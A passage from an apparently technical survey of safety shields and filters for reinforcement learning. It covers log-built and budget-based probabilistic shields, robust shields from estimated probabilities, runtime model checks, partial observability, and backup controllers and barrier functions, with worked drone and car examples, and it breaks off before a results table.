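Heck and colleagues prove that these examples are typical. The optimistic shield never alters a safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices in any single run are consistent with some safe policy, which may not be the agent's own policy. At the tower, it allows policy D. The pessimistic shield is always safe, and it interferes only if the choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. At the tower, it blocks both crashes. If the threshold is 0, both shields behave exactly like an absolute shield.

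### Building a shield from logs

There is room between these extremes. At the tower, a shield can safely allow the crash on the left as long as it blocks the one on the right, or the reverse. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if it cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Such shields always exist, and an environment usually has many, but there is no known general method for computing one directly. One can, however, approach a saturated shield step by step, using records of what the agent tends to do:

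1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next entry from the log, which consists of a history and the choice that the agent proposed there.
3. Add this choice to the shield, together with the earlier choices that lead to it.
4. Compute the risk of the most dangerous policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
5. Keep the addition if this risk is at most the threshold, and otherwise discard it.

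In the flight with two short cuts, suppose the first entry in the log is the first short cut. Allowing it raises the worst risk to 0.19, so the procedure keeps it. Allowing the second short cut after the first would raise the worst risk to 0.271, so the procedure discards that entry. Allowing the second short cut after a detour leaves the worst risk at 0.19, so the procedure keeps that entry. The finished shield allows either short cut but not both.

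The order of the log affects which actions the shield allows. At the tower, whichever crash comes first uses up the whole threshold, so the procedure rejects the other. An early entry of little use can prevent the shield from allowing a valuable action later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries through another shield.

The log can also grow while the agent is operating. The shield then blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, adds it after the episode if it is safe to do so, and allows it from the next episode onwards. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee. Suppose policy D flies past the tower behind a shield that starts with only the safest actions. If the gust carries the drone to the left, the shield adds the choice that leads to a crash on the left, computes a worst risk of 0.5 and allows it. If the gust carries the drone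 to the right, the shield does the same with the choice that leads to a crash on the right. Each updated shield would be safe if it had been in place from take-off, but the gust determines which one applies, and the drone crashes either way. Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield is fixed before the gust.

Heck and colleagues compared their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery grids, the larger with about 87,000 states. On each, they tested three thresholds with an agent that ignored safety, one trained to prefer safe choices and one that acted at random, for 36 combinations in total. The comparison included an additive local rule, which limits how far the risk of a choice may exceed that of the safest one.

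The additive rule broke the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the power-management problem it blocked nothing, so the agent that ignored safety failed with a probability of 0.479 even when the threshold was 0.01. The shields built from logs are provably safe, and they usually allowed more than the other shields that met the threshold. Results for the smaller drone grid, with the agent that ignored safety and a threshold of 0.2, show the trade-off:

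| Shield | Probability of failure | Choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0 | 20.7% |
| Additive local rule | 0.240 | 100% |
| Log-built, updated between episodes | 0.160 | 53.8% |
| Log-built in advance | 0.200 | 65.6% |
| Log-built, ignoring history | 0.054 | 23.9% |

The benefit depends heavily on the threshold and the agent. When Heck and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.01 in the same test, the shield built in advance allowed only 21.8 per cent of choices, barely more than the absolute shield. For the random agent on this grid, this shield allowed no more than the absolute shield at any threshold, probably because such an agent seldom repeats a history. The version that ignores history, and so makes one decision per state, allowed more choices for the random agent. The pessimistic shield was far too restrictive in these tests, and the optimistic one had no advantage over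 the additive rule.

The computation was manageable. Even the version that updated between episodes handled at least 700 decisions per second, and no version needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. In most cases, the shields were nearly as permissive after 40,000 logged steps as they ever became. However, the agents in these tests had finished training. While an agent is still learning, its behaviour changes, so older log entries may become useless.

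### Dividing a risk budget in advance

The impossibility theorem depends on the shield having so little information. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the conflict by requiring the agent to declare, along with its action, how much risk it may still take in each possible next state.

Every state s comes with a violation budget q, an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state from there. At the start, q equals the risk threshold. At each step, the agent picks an action a and assigns a budget q(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield accepts only assignments that meet two conditions:

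1. The average of the new budgets is at most the current one: Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q.
2. No new budget is lower than the smallest achievable risk: q(s′) ≥ L(s′).

If the agent randomises between several actions, the first condition applies to the average over those actions. The environment then moves to a next state, and the budget assigned to that state becomes the current budget.

The second condition ensures that the agent always has a permitted action. If q is at least L(s), the agent can take the safest action and assign each next state its smallest achievable risk. The condition also forces the agent to assign a budget of 1 to every unsafe state, since L is 1 there.

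The safety proof shows by induction on h that, from a state with budget q, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most q. For h = 0, this holds because an unsafe state has a budget of 1 and every other state has a risk of 0. Suppose the claim holds for h steps. The risk over h + 1 steps is the average of the next states' h-step risks. By assumption, this is at most the average of their budgets, which the first condition limits to q. The bound therefore holds for every horizon and for runs of unlimited length.

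At the tower, the drone starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the gust, it must declare budgets for the left and the right that average at most 0.5. It may crash on a side only if it declared a budget of 1 for that side.

| Policy | Budget on the left | Budget on the right | Average | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | yes |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

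The shield accepts all three safe policies and rejects D. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. Such a shield cannot distinguish B from D on the left of the tower, where both propose the same action after the same history. With budgets, B and D have to make different declarations before the gust. If D declares the same budgets as B, it can crash on the left but has no budget to crash on the right.

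Budgets also handle the two short cuts correctly. The drone starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first short cut, the crash has a budget of 1 and a probability of 0.1, which leaves at most (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.111 for the rest of the flight. The second short cut would require a budget of 0.19, so the shield does not allow it outright. If the drone takes the first detour, it keeps the full 0.2 and may take the second short cut.

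The agent can still use a small remaining budget by choosing at random between a riskier action and a safer one. With a budget of 0.111, the drone may take the second short cut with a probability of about 12 per cent and the detour otherwise. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' software can do this when the network selects an action that exceeds the budget. It mixes that action with a safer one, giving the network's action the highest probability that the budget permits.

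The guarantee holds only if the program does not underestimate L, the smallest achievable risk. Repeating the recursion for xₕ approaches L from below, so stopping early produces values that are too low. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use related algorithms that compute upper bounds. If the values of L are exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies within the threshold. Slightly high values may reduce the agent's reward, but this loss disappears as the bounds improve, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the threshold.

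They tested the method on several grid worlds, a data-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man whose safety model has more than 100,000 states. The thresholds ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the threshold throughout training and earned all or nearly all of the possible reward in the grid worlds. Two standard algorithms for constrained learning, one of which uses the weighted-cost method, learned to stay within the threshold but earned much less reward. The shielded agent learned more slowly than an unshielded one, especially where the most direct route was too dangerous and it had to find another.

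The threshold applies to each run separately. With a threshold of 0.01, 10,000 training episodes may include about 100 failures on average, which is acceptable in a simulator but perhaps not with real drones. The agent must also learn to divide its budget, which makes the learning problem larger. A network trained without budgets doesn't output any, so this shield, unlike an absolute one, cannot simply be placed in front of an existing policy. The method also requires known transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends it to probabilities estimated from data, and *ProSh* (2025) uses budgets for expected discounted cost without a known model.

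## Shields when the model is unknown, incomplete or wrong

A shield depends on the accuracy of its model, so it will not keep the agent out of a dangerous state that the model marks as harmless. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot make a vision system label an object correctly, a limit that a more accurate physics model would not remove. If a drone's vision system mistakes a tower for open air, the shield will let the drone fly into it.

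Unknown probabilities are the easiest of these gaps to fill, because data can fill it.

### Estimating probabilities with error margins

Suppose a drone steers north from the same cell 1,000 times and a gust pushes it off course 50 times. The obvious estimate of the probability of such a gust is 5 per cent, but the true value may be higher. If it is, a shield that relies only on the estimate would understate the danger.

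Hoeffding's inequality supplies a margin. After N independent samples, the observed frequency differs from the true probability by at most η, with confidence 1 − δ, where

η = √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

For 1,000 samples and 99 per cent confidence, η is about 0.051, so the true probability of a gust lies between 0 and 10 per cent. Taking 100 times as many samples makes the margin ten times smaller.

A shield needs many such estimates, and its proof may fail if even one of them is off by more than its margin. With 10,000 transitions and a 1 per cent chance of error for each, up to 100 margins could be wrong on average. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error equally among all transitions, so that each gets δ/10,000. The margins then become wider:

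| Samples of each action | Margin for a single transition | Margin when 10,000 transitions share the 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.163 | ±0.269 |
| 1,000 | ±0.051 | ±0.085 |
| 100,000 | ±0.005 | ±0.009 |

When the confidence is shared among the transitions, the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions. About 2.7 times as many samples restore the original margin. The need for separate samples for every action in every state adds far more to the total.

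Hoeffding's margin has the same width whether the event is rare or common. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, whose width depends on the observed frequency. For 50 gusts in 1,000 trials, the interval is about 3 to 7 per cent.

Neither method can show that something never happens. If the drone steers north 1,000 times without a gust, gusts may still occur once in 10,000 moves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore have to assume that the designer knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. With a minimum of 1 per cent, 1,000 identical outcomes are enough to rule out any other outcome at 99 per cent confidence. With a minimum of 0.1 per cent, it takes about 5,300.

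### Planning for the worst case within the margins

A robust MDP is an MDP in which each action has a set of possible probability distributions over next states instead of a single one. Here the set 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution that fits the intervals. The smallest risk that the agent can be sure of achieving is then the smallest solution β of

β(s) = min over actions a of max over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′) · β(s′),

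with β(s) = 1 in every unsafe state. This is the recursion from the previous section with an opponent added. The agent picks the safest action, and the opponent then picks the worst distribution that the data still permit. A shield can also use a larger β, as long as the left side is never smaller than the right.

On the map with a building in 5A to 5D, steering east in 1A led to a crash about once in 8,400 attempts when the probability of a gust was 5 per cent. Suppose the data show only that this probability lies between 0 and 10 per cent in each cell. In 1A the worst case is a probability of zero, because calm air takes the drone to 2A, while a gust would carry it to safety in 2B. In each of the next three cells, starting with 2A, the worst case is 10 per cent. The worst-case risk of a crash is therefore 0.1³, or one in 1,000.

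This explains why the shield needs both ends of each interval. It also shows one reason the shield is overly cautious. The recursion treats each cell separately, so it allows for no wind in 1A and strong wind in a neighbouring cell, which is impossible if the same wind blows over the whole map.

### What robust shields guarantee

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues combine the worst-case recursion with violation budgets. The agent again declares how much risk it may take in each next state, and the average of these budgets must stay within the current budget under every distribution in the set. If the worst-case risk at the start is within the threshold, the agent always has a permitted choice, and every shielded policy keeps its risk within the threshold in every MDP that fits the intervals. The real environment is one of these MDPs with the chosen confidence, so the guarantee holds there with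 the same confidence.

Proving that the shield reduces reward only slightly requires stronger assumptions. The worst-case risk at the start must be strictly below the threshold, and rewards must be bounded. The simplified model used for safety must also contain enough information to determine the full history of a run. That condition fails if the wind depends on the temperature and the model omits temperature. A policy that takes a shortcut only on cold, calm days may well be safe, but a shield that does not track temperature cannot certify it.

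Under these conditions, the best shielded policy approaches the best safe policy as data accumulate. For undiscounted rewards, however, the bound on the remaining loss depends on how long runs take to settle into a safe or unsafe end, and the general estimate of that time grows exponentially with the number of states.

The experiments compared these robust shields with shields computed from plain estimates, using 10 to 20,000 samples per action on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man. With few or moderately many samples, the shields based on plain estimates often missed the safety threshold, even where the agent earned a high reward. The robust shields met it throughout, but the agent earned less reward when data were scarce. On slippery Pac-Man, the intervals from the smallest samples were so wide that no shield could satisfy the threshold. With more data,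 rewards came close to those under a fully known model.

The failures of the plain estimates are convincing because they were large enough to show up in a small test. The successes of the robust shields are weaker evidence. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, averaged over three random seeds, and a policy that fails on 1 per cent of runs will complete 15 episodes without failing 86 per cent of the time, so the case for these shields at small thresholds depends on the proof.

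The proof also does not cover safety during data collection. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a simulator to sample every action in every state. A real drone that steered north 1,000 times from 4C, right beside the building, would crash about 50 times.

### Learning from existing records

Where trial runs are too dangerous, the designer may have to build a shield from records of past operation. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) does this with a fixed dataset generated by an earlier policy, the baseline. The designer has to know which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible. The method estimates the transition probabilities from the data, with error margins from Hoeffding's inequality.

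For each action, the program computes the worst-case probability that the agent will fail to reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. The shield blocks the action if this probability exceeds a limit. A learning algorithm then improves the baseline, using only the actions that remain.

The algorithm, called SPIBB, changes the baseline policy only where the records contain enough examples and copies it elsewhere. This is sensible if the baseline is safe, as earlier work of this kind assumed. Galesloot and colleagues drop that assumption and shield the baseline first. They remove the actions the shield blocks and divide the probability of those actions equally among the allowed ones.

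At the chosen confidence level, every allowed action leaves the agent some way to keep its future risk within the limit. Like the per-action limits described earlier, this guarantee does not bound the risk of a whole run.

The guarantee also assumes that every state has at least one allowed action. Where none exists, the software picks the least risky action and any others close to it, so the guarantee no longer holds in that state. Small datasets make this likely. One of the four test environments, Frozen Lake, is an 8-by-8 grid with fewer than 800 transitions. At the 90 per cent overall confidence used in the tests, five samples of an action give a margin of almost ±1, which is too wide to rule anything out, and a margin of ±0.1 takes about 480 samples. Hoeffding's inequality also applies to an interval centred on the observed frequency, but Galesloot and colleagues centre theirs on an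 estimate that prior assumptions pull towards equal probabilities. The difference shrinks with more data, but with few samples the interval would need to be wider to justify the stated confidence.

Even so, the shield helped most when data were scarce. Galesloot and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and looked at both the average and the worst ten runs. In their largest environment, a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst ten runs with a shield were better than the average run without one at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but never reached the goal. Because the margins are so wide when data are scarce, the gains probably come much more from ranking actions by their worst-case risk than from the formal guarantee.

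In some environments, the shielded baseline got worse as the dataset grew, because narrower margins put more actions under a fixed limit.

### Carrying evidence from one state to another

All these methods treat each state separately, so the shield cannot apply what the drone learns about the wind in one cell to the next. They are unworkable with continuous positions and speeds, because the system almost never visits exactly the same state twice.

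Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, assume that all states share a common structure. In a linear MDP, the probability that action u in state x leads into a set A has the form

P(A | x, u) = φ₁(x, u) · ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u) · ν_d(A).

The designer knows the features φ, while the unknown parts ν, which are the same everywhere, are learned from data. The method looks for a set of states in which some policy can keep the system for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it uses a least-squares fit to predict the probability of staying in the set for the remaining steps, then subtracts a margin that is larger where similar data are sparse. It discards states where this cautious estimate falls below 1 − ε and repeats the process until no more states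 drop out.

The surviving set is only a candidate, because a search that tries many sets on the same data will tend to pick one that looks safe partly by luck. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore require a test on a second, independent dataset before the shield uses the candidate. The agent also needs an initial safe set to collect its first data safely.

They tried the method on a variant of MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. Without a shield, 9 of 30 training runs stayed within the permitted positions and speeds throughout, while with the shield all 30 did. This held for two learning algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 with one and fell from 23 to 20 with the other, perhaps because the shield blocked some of the fast driving needed to climb the hill.

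The result is encouraging, but it does not follow from the theorem. Hashimoto and colleagues tuned the margin by hand instead of deriving it from a confidence level. The car's motion is also deterministic, and no finite list of features can represent a continuous deterministic motion exactly in the form above. The researchers present the linear model as a practical compromise and do not claim that physical systems obey it.

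### Keeping a way back

*RECREG* trains a backup policy to minimise the probability of a violation while the task policy learns to earn reward. The shield allows a proposed action at step t only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy stays below a step budget εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action. The step budgets add up to at most the overall threshold ε.

With known probabilities, a program can compute these risks exactly. Without them, the model-based version estimates the probabilities from visit counts and checks each action up to a fixed horizon, on the assumption that every unacceptable risk shows up within it. Its guarantee requires on the order of

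(H/ε′)² · |S| · ln(|A||S|/δ)

visits to each action in each state, where H is the horizon, ε′ the tolerated estimation error, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. For a small problem with 100 states, 4 actions, a horizon of 10, an error of 0.001 and 99 per cent confidence, this is about 100 billion visits, leaving aside a constant factor. Until then the agent learns without the promised protection, and the version without a model offers none before it converges.

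Even with exact risks, the main safety theorem appears to need a stronger condition. It requires the backup policy's risk at the start to be below ε and the step budgets to sum to at most ε, but it doesn't limit the two together. Suppose a 50-step flight has a threshold ε of 5 per cent and a budget of 0.1 per cent per step. Take-off carries an unavoidable 4 per cent risk, after which a perfectly safe route exists. The backup policy meets the condition and handles the take-off. On each of the remaining 49 steps, the shield allows the task policy to take an action with a risk of just under 0.1 per cent. The total risk is then about 8.6 per cent. Requiring the initial risk and the step budgets together to stay within ε would fix this.

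On a range of small environments, the method reached the required safety level over the last 100 training episodes in almost all cases, falling short mainly in the larger environments. This measure excludes the early episodes, when the estimates are poorest. In a direct comparison where the probabilities were known, the agent also earned more reward in all four environments than one using the violation budgets of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, for example 26.3 against 19.0 on a grid world. The budget method permits better policies in principle, but the agent learned more easily with the simpler rule.

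*RECREG* also extends the idea to large neural networks that learn to predict the environment from images. In the Atari game Seaquest, one requirement was that the submarine surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The agent kept violations low and scored higher than the alternatives tested. Its safety depends on how accurate the learned predictions are, and nobody has a bound on that accuracy.

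### Checking the model during operation

Error margins allow for a wrong probability, but not for an event that every model under consideration leaves out, such as a burst pipe. The system can at best detect such an event and react.

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, generates runtime checks from a model that a theorem prover has already shown to be safe. One check tests whether the proof covers a proposed control action. Another compares successive measurements to see whether the change between them is consistent with the model.

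According to the water tank model, the level falls by at most one litre per step while the inlet is closed. When the pipe bursts and the level drops from five litres to three, the check fails immediately. If the fallback then opens the inlet, the tank loses only one litre per step, so the level stays at or above one litre for two more steps, which may be enough time to shut off the supply to consumers. Without the check, the policy would leave the inlet closed at three litres, and the tank would violate its specification on the second step instead of the third.

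The proof covers a run as long as every check succeeds. But a check fails only after the system has departed from the model, and by then the proof no longer applies. There is also no guarantee that the fallback will work in a situation that nobody modelled. If the first unexpected event is itself the accident, the check detects it too late to prevent it.

In 2018, Fulton and Platzer used these checks to build a learning method called justified speculative control. While measurements agree with the model, the agent may explore only the actions that the proof allows. Once the measurements and the model disagree, that restriction is no longer justified, and the agent tries to learn how to return to conditions that the model describes. This is more useful than following rules derived from a false model, but the agent learns without any guarantee during this phase.

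Sometimes the designer knows the form of the model but not the values of its parameters. For these cases, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, have an expert prove safety once for a model with unknown parameters, and a statistical procedure narrows the parameters down during operation. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second whose brakes can slow it by at least b metres per second squared needs at most 20²/(2b) metres to stop. If the designer can guarantee only b = 4, the shield must start braking 50 metres before an obstacle. Once measurements establish b = 6 with enough confidence, about 33 metres is enough, and the original proof still applies. The shield starts out cautious and becomes more permissive as it learns. However, the equation must have the right form and the measurements must stay relevant, since data from a dry road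 do not justify braking late in the rain.

### Hidden states and mistaken perception

The shields described so far receive the true current state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a shield receives only an observation, such as a camera image or a noisy position, which may fit several states. Finding the best policy for a POMDP is hard, and for some objectives undecidable, so shields for POMDPs identify only some of the safe actions.

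*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr et al., 2023) shields an agent that cannot fully observe the system's state by tracking every state the system might be in. After each action, the program collects all states that could follow from the current set and removes those that do not fit the new observation. The shield allows an action only if it is safe from every state in the set. This method requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not their probabilities.

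When a shield cannot tell which of several states the agent is in, it needs an action that is safe in all of them, and there may be none even if each state has a safe action of its own. Suppose that, in fog, a drone's instruments place it either just south or just west of a tower, and it can only steer north or east. Steering east is safe if the drone is south of the tower but hits the tower if it is west, and the reverse is true of steering north. The shield has to act earlier and keep the drone from losing track of its position near a tower.

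There are also far more sets of states than states. A map with 400 cells has 2⁴⁰⁰ sets of possible positions. Most never arise, but a program may still be unable to examine all those that do. It can stop early and allow only actions it has already shown to be safe. Such a shield is still sound, but it may block many harmless actions or fail to find any safe way to start. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* nonetheless reports that people have built shields of this kind for non-trivial examples, and that they can speed up learning.

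Camera errors also fit into this framework, at least in principle, but the designer of an absolute shield faces the same choice as with motor failures. The designer can include in the model the possibility that the camera reports "clear" in front of a tower, in which case the shield may never let the drone take off, or leave it out and lose the guarantee the first time the camera makes that mistake.

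A middle course, which *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends for sensors that seldom fail, is to assign probabilities to sensor errors. These probabilities are hard to estimate. If a camera misses a tower in 1 per cent of images and the errors are independent, the chance of three misses in a row is one in a million. But glare that hides the tower in one image will usually hide it in the next, so the true chance may be close to 1 per cent. Test images give an error rate with a margin of error, as for any other transition, but the estimate applies only to conditions like those in the test. Alarms for unfamiliar images can help in other conditions, though they offer a different kind of guarantee.

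ModelPlex-style checks do not solve this problem, because they compare the model with sensor readings, and a camera that keeps missing the tower gives the same readings as it would in open air.

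## Backup controllers and safety filters for continuous systems

A table of allowed actions works for a drone that moves from cell to cell, but a car's position and speed vary continuously, so no table can list every combination. Many limits on such systems must also hold at every instant. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's motor torque, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware.

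Before the learned policy takes each action, a program checks whether the system could still reach a safe state afterwards. If it could not, the program intervenes.

### Switching to a backup controller in time

Lui Sha's Simplex architecture consists of a complex controller, such as a learned policy, a simple backup controller, and a rule for switching between them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reduces the rule to one test. The program predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the backup controller can provably keep the system safe starting from that state, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller acts. Either way, the system stays in the region where the backup works, and this region is an inductive invariant.

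Suppose a car approaches a wall at 10 m/s, and the backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop, but a rule that switches at 10 metres acts too late. The program checks the car only every 0.1 seconds, and until the next check the policy may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². In that time the car covers

10 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² = 1.015 m

and speeds up to 10.3 m/s. It then needs 10.3²/(2 × 5) = 10.609 metres to stop, so the total is about 11.6 metres. In general, the policy may stay in control for another period T only if

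d ≥ vT + ½aT² + (v + aT)²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed, a the worst-case acceleration and b the braking rate. With a rule that switches at 10 metres, a car 10.5 metres away would pass the check. At the next check it would be 9.5 metres away, and it would hit the wall at about 3.4 m/s despite full braking.

Now suppose the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s². A car at 10 m/s passes the check at 11.624 metres from the wall. If the policy then accelerates, the car has 10.6 metres left at the next check but needs 13.3 to stop, and it hits the wall at 4.6 m/s, or about 17 km/h. The rule has certified an unsafe state, because stopping from 10 m/s now takes 12.5 metres and even immediate braking would not have prevented the crash. With the correct braking rate, the rule would have required 14.3 metres.

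### Computing the safe region in advance

For the car, a short formula describes the safe region. For most systems, a program has to compute it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does for continuous systems what the backward search did for the drone's map. Let ℓ(x) be the margin by which state x satisfies the safety property, which is negative if x is unsafe. The program computes

V(x) = max over control strategies of min over disturbances and times t of ℓ(x(t)).

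This is the smallest margin the system will ever have, starting from x, if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible. The safe region is the set of states where V is at least zero. If the car's margin is its distance to the wall and there are no disturbances, V = d − v²/(2b), the distance left once the car has stopped.

The filter lets the policy act while V is large enough. When V gets close to zero, the filter applies the action that keeps V as high as possible. The threshold for intervening depends on the time between checks. At 10 m/s, V can fall by 1.624 metres in the 0.1 seconds between checks, so, as before, the filter must intervene if V is below that.

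Inside the safe region, a suitable action always exists. If an unexpectedly strong disturbance pushes the system out, the guarantee no longer applies, but V still shows which action comes closest to avoiding a violation. Hobbs and colleagues point out that steering back towards the safe region may not be the best response, since reducing the damage may matter more if a collision is inevitable.

The main limitation is memory and computing time, because the standard method stores V on a grid. With 100 values per variable, a system with four variables needs 100 million grid points, and one with six needs a trillion. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about four variables. Even a drone that can fly only in a vertical plane has six (two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt and one for rate of rotation).

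Set-based reachability avoids the grid by enclosing all the states that could follow an action in a simple geometric shape and checking whether the shape stays inside the safe region. For most kinds of shape, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of variables. However, the shape usually includes states that the system cannot reach, so the filter blocks some harmless actions. In one method that Krasowski and colleagues describe, when the agent proposes an unsafe action, the filter samples random actions near it and takes the closest safe one. If none of them is safe, it uses an emergency action that it has already verified.

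### Limiting how fast the safety margin shrinks

A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. For a system with dynamics ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the filter chooses the action u closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so the margin can shrink quickly while it is large, only slowly near the edge, and not at all on it. The constraint is linear in u, so a standard solver can find the closest action quickly.

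For the car, h = 2bd − v² is positive whenever the car can still stop. Its rate of change is −2bv − 2vu, where u is the acceleration. With α(h) = γh, the constraint becomes

u ≤ −b + γh/(2v).

At 10 m/s, with b = 5 and γ = 1 per second, the filter sets these limits:

| Distance to the wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 26 m | 160 | 3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 100 | 0 |
| 15 m | 50 | −2.5 m/s² |
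| 11.6 m | 16 | −4.2 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter starts to limit the policy at 26 metres, long before the Simplex rule would, but this lets the car slow down gradually instead of braking fully at the last moment.

A higher γ delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. Too high a value can break the guarantee, which assumes that the filter updates continuously. With γ = 20, the filter still lets a car at 10 m/s accelerate at 3 m/s² when it is 10.8 metres from the wall. If the next update comes 0.1 seconds later, the car has 9.8 metres left but needs 10.6 to stop. A filter that updates at intervals therefore needs an extra margin.

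Finding a suitable h is usually the hardest part. The obvious choice for the car, h = d, fails because its rate of change is −v, which the filter cannot immediately change by adjusting the acceleration. Researchers have extended the method to such cases by also constraining higher derivatives. For complex systems, the computation needed to construct h can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and moving obstacles make h even harder to construct.

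If the system's actuators can always keep it in the region that h describes, the solver always has an action to choose from. But suppose the designer assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s² when the real limit is 4. When the car is moving at 10 m/s and is 11 metres from the wall, the filter requires a deceleration of at least 4.5 m/s². If the solver enforces the real limit, it will find no solution. The car can no longer stop in time, so a backup controller can only brake as hard as possible to reduce the speed of impact.

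Small rounding errors can also prevent the solver from finding a solution even when a safe action exists, as Krasowski and colleagues encountered in practice. A backup controller does help in that case, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend always having one.

### Keeping a verified plan in hand

A predictive filter needs only a small safe region M in advance. At each step, it looks for a plan of L actions that leads into M:

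minimise the distance between u₀ and the proposed action, subject to

- x₀ = the current state and xₖ₊₁ = F(xₖ, uₖ) for every step, where F is the model
- every action uₖ within the actuator limits
- every state xₖ safe, and the last state x_L in M.

The filter carries out only the first action, u₀, and then plans again. For the car, M can be the set of all states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its M can be a set of states in which it circles in a safe place. For a spacecraft, M can be a safe orbit.

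If the filter finds no new plan, it carries out the rest of the previous one. That plan leads into M, where a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. A failed search after the first step is therefore harmless if the model is accurate. To allow for disturbances, the filter must check every path they could cause, not just the predicted one.

The plan must be long enough to reach M. From 10 m/s, the car needs two seconds to stop, or 20 actions of 0.1 seconds each. A filter that plans only 15 actions ahead would find no plan even if the wall were 100 metres away. The designer can either lengthen the plan, which takes more computing time during operation and makes the prediction less accurate, or compute a larger M beforehand.

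A variant that needs less computation simulates a fixed backup controller after the proposed action instead of searching for a plan. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs that use a backup controller by the states in which each leaves the proposed action unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues note that the backup controller can even be a neural network. The filter checks each simulated path before relying on it, and if the network's path is unsafe, the filter uses the last safe one.

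These simulations usually check the system only at separate points in time. A fast drone could hit a cable between two predicted positions, so the designer needs short time steps or an extra margin around obstacles.

### Learning behind a filter

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways to correct unsafe actions on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a drone in a vertical plane. They used the same safe region throughout and tested five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each.

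- **Replacement** substituted a random safe action for each unsafe one.
- **Projection** substituted the closest safe action.
- **Masking** rescaled the policy's output so that it could select only safe actions.

All three prevented every violation, whereas the unfiltered agents still committed some after their training had converged. In the drone task, replacement produced the highest average reward and needed far fewer interventions than the other two.

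Projection, which changes an unsafe action as little as possible, gives worse results than replacing it with a random safe one. Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection puts actions on the edge of the permitted range, which often leaves the agent few safe options at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any may be left. The weaker result for masking may come from the method they had to invent for continuous actions, which works only if the safe actions form a box centred in the full range.

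Penalising the agent for each intervention led to the highest reward and the fewest interventions, for both replacement and projection. In an earlier test on a small grid, however, Alshiekh and colleagues found that penalised agents learned worse paths. The newer comparison covers more algorithms and random seeds, but both of its tasks consist of keeping a simple system stable. An agent that has to operate close to a limit to do its job may respond differently to penalties.

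Many studies that report an advantage for safe learning methods are hard to trust. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate several of them from the original code. Some studies gave the safe agents easier starting positions or tuned only the new method. Others let the ordinary agents continue after a crash, so they also had to learn to recover. Almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared after the team corrected for such differences.

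### Policies that depend on their filter

Hamilton and colleagues then trained 880 agents, in 88 configurations with ten random seeds each, and tested them with and without a filter. The agents had to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The docking filter enforced a speed limit that was about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres from the target and fell as the spacecraft approached.

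With a Simplex filter that simulated its backup controller, agents trained with the PPO algorithm docked successfully in the following share of tests:
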